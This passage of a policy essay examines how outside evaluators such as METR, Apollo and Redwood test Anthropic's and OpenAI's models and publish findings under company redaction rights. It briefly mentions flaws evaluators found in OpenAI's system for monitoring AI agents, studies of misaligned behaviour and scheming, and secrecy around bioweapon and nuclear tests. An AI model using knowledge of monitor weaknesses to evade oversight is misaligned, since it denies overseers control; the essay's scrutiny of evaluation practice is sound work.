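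Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that this included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, or limits that might stop the acceleration of AI R&D. Readers therefore learned that METR saw no major bottlenecks but could not examine its reasons.

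Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the evidence was commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to move faster. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't tell which explains a particular redaction. McCandlish also said the study had begun before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them.

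METR still published an unwelcome conclusion while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a related review, it said that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also told readers that redactions had removed some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions. This disclosure is much more informative than an unexplained gap, but readers must still trust METR's judgement.

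### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI had tested embedded evaluation before it agreed to the new terms. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents from 21 July to 11 August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both worked under escort, on OpenAI's devices, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. They said they expected more openness in future.

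The agreements announced on 16 November gave some evaluators better terms. A team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. According to terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

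The four assessors study different things and have different rights. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but a broader study of monitoring still depends on further agreement. Goodfire, which studies models' internal calculations, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some findings.

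Transluce will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This limit could hide important findings. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was higher than the company's earlier figure because METR's included unreleased models.

The table compares the terms for publishing.

| Work | The company's power over publication | What evaluators could tell readers |
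|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI approved the text | METR disclosed the approval and later listed the redactions |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Companies approved non-public facts but not the report | METR noted redactions that it considered highly relevant |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, summer 2026 | OpenAI could redact a public summary | They could not independently disclose redactions |
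| METR embedded at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | METR can question them publicly |
| Apollo embedded at OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Apollo can explain their effect on its conclusions |

Critics objected more to the scope of OpenAI's agreements than to the publication terms. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have no access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. The researchers OpenAI had dismissed that autumn also accused it of retreating from Altman's promise.

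OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It describes the assessments as a first phase. Transluce, for example, may return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access. The terms of the next phase, once settled, will make it clearer whether OpenAI has retreated.

### What should stay secret

Some details of dangerous-capability tests would help an attacker, but the risk lasts longer in some subjects than in others. In cybersecurity, an evaluator can withhold the details of a software flaw until the company fixes it. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though neither had verified this. Once a fix works, evaluators have less reason to keep the flaw secret, unless describing it would also expose a weakness elsewhere.

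A test of whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus may include correct solutions to steps where beginners usually fail. These solutions could remain useful for years, because biology may have no equivalent of a software patch. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, since a later model may learn the answers during training. An evaluator can still publish the general subject, the number of questions, how experts performed and the model's score. The dispute over H5N1 papers showed that someone must also decide which legitimate researchers can see the rest.

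Testing AI models for knowledge of nuclear weapons also raises a legal problem, because US law classifies weapons design information by default. A model's correct answer could be secret, and a company employee may lack the clearance to judge it. Since 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, whose specialists have tested its models in a secure setting. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that its staff could use to build a filter for dangerous conversations. This lets a company act on the findings of classified work without publishing the test questions or the models' answers.

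Outsiders cannot check the results of classified testing or find out which subjects the government examined. A government could publish the number and general type of tests, whether a model crossed an agreed threshold, and who reviewed the conclusion. Any of these could be sensitive in a particular case, but they reveal much less than a weapons design or a working attack.

Governments may also restrict each other's access. The United States has reportedly asked for a delay in sharing models with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. A delay could have security reasons, such as protecting a newly discovered vulnerability. But it would also give a second institute less time before release to find any dangers the first had missed.

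### Remedies for missing findings and unasked questions

A redaction statement tells readers whether a company removed something important. It would be more useful if it also gave the type of information removed, the reason, and whether the evaluator agreed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires something similar for the safety documents that developers must publish. A developer may redact trade secrets or information that could endanger security, but must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted original for five years. Such a rule can reveal that evidence was removed, but it can't reveal that a study was never done.

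STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers from several organisations proposed in 2025, sets out what an AI company should report about its chemical and biological tests. For each test, the company should report its relevance to a real threat, how it was built and scored, the effort made to draw out the model's full abilities, the results, comparisons with human or other baselines, and how the company interpreted the results. Readers can use STREAM to notice what a published test lacks, such as a human comparison, but they can't reliably use it to find a test that the company never ran, because they start from the tests in the report.

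AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Using it before signing a contract could help an evaluator resist a company's demand for control over the conclusions. Compliance would not guarantee that the evaluation addressed the most important question. For example, an evaluator free to publish everything it learns about one training run cannot report on other runs that it had no permission to study.

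Disclosing the terms can reveal some of these missing questions, especially if evaluators publish their plans before negotiating. METR did this in October, when it proposed a broad survey of misalignment that included internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in November that it had agreed on a narrower scope with METR. Comparing the two documents shows what METR wanted to study but could not, at least in the first phase. Greenblatt's list of exclusions similarly showed what the Hugging Face inquiry left out.

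Evaluators could routinely publish their proposed questions, the agreed scope, and any questions left unanswered. Apollo Research has promised that its OpenAI reports will include questions it could not assess. Its *Scheming research* also records that Apollo declined to provide a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, so readers know that an expected judgement is missing. Companies that withdraw from a joint study should have to let the evaluator report their withdrawal, even if the reason stays private.

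This method can't detect questions that evaluators leave out of their proposals because they expect a refusal. Private interviews or anonymous surveys of evaluators could uncover some of these. People who don't depend on company access could also write a common list of questions, and every evaluator could report whether it had investigated each one and, if not, why.

Legal rights would make these remedies less dependent on a company's goodwill. A law could guarantee publication of an evaluator's conclusions, protect it from losing access in retaliation, and let an independent body with security clearance settle disputes over redactions. Those rights would protect only the answers to questions already asked. To get neglected questions investigated, the law would also have to let a regulator or another independent body choose the subjects and compel companies to provide the necessary access.
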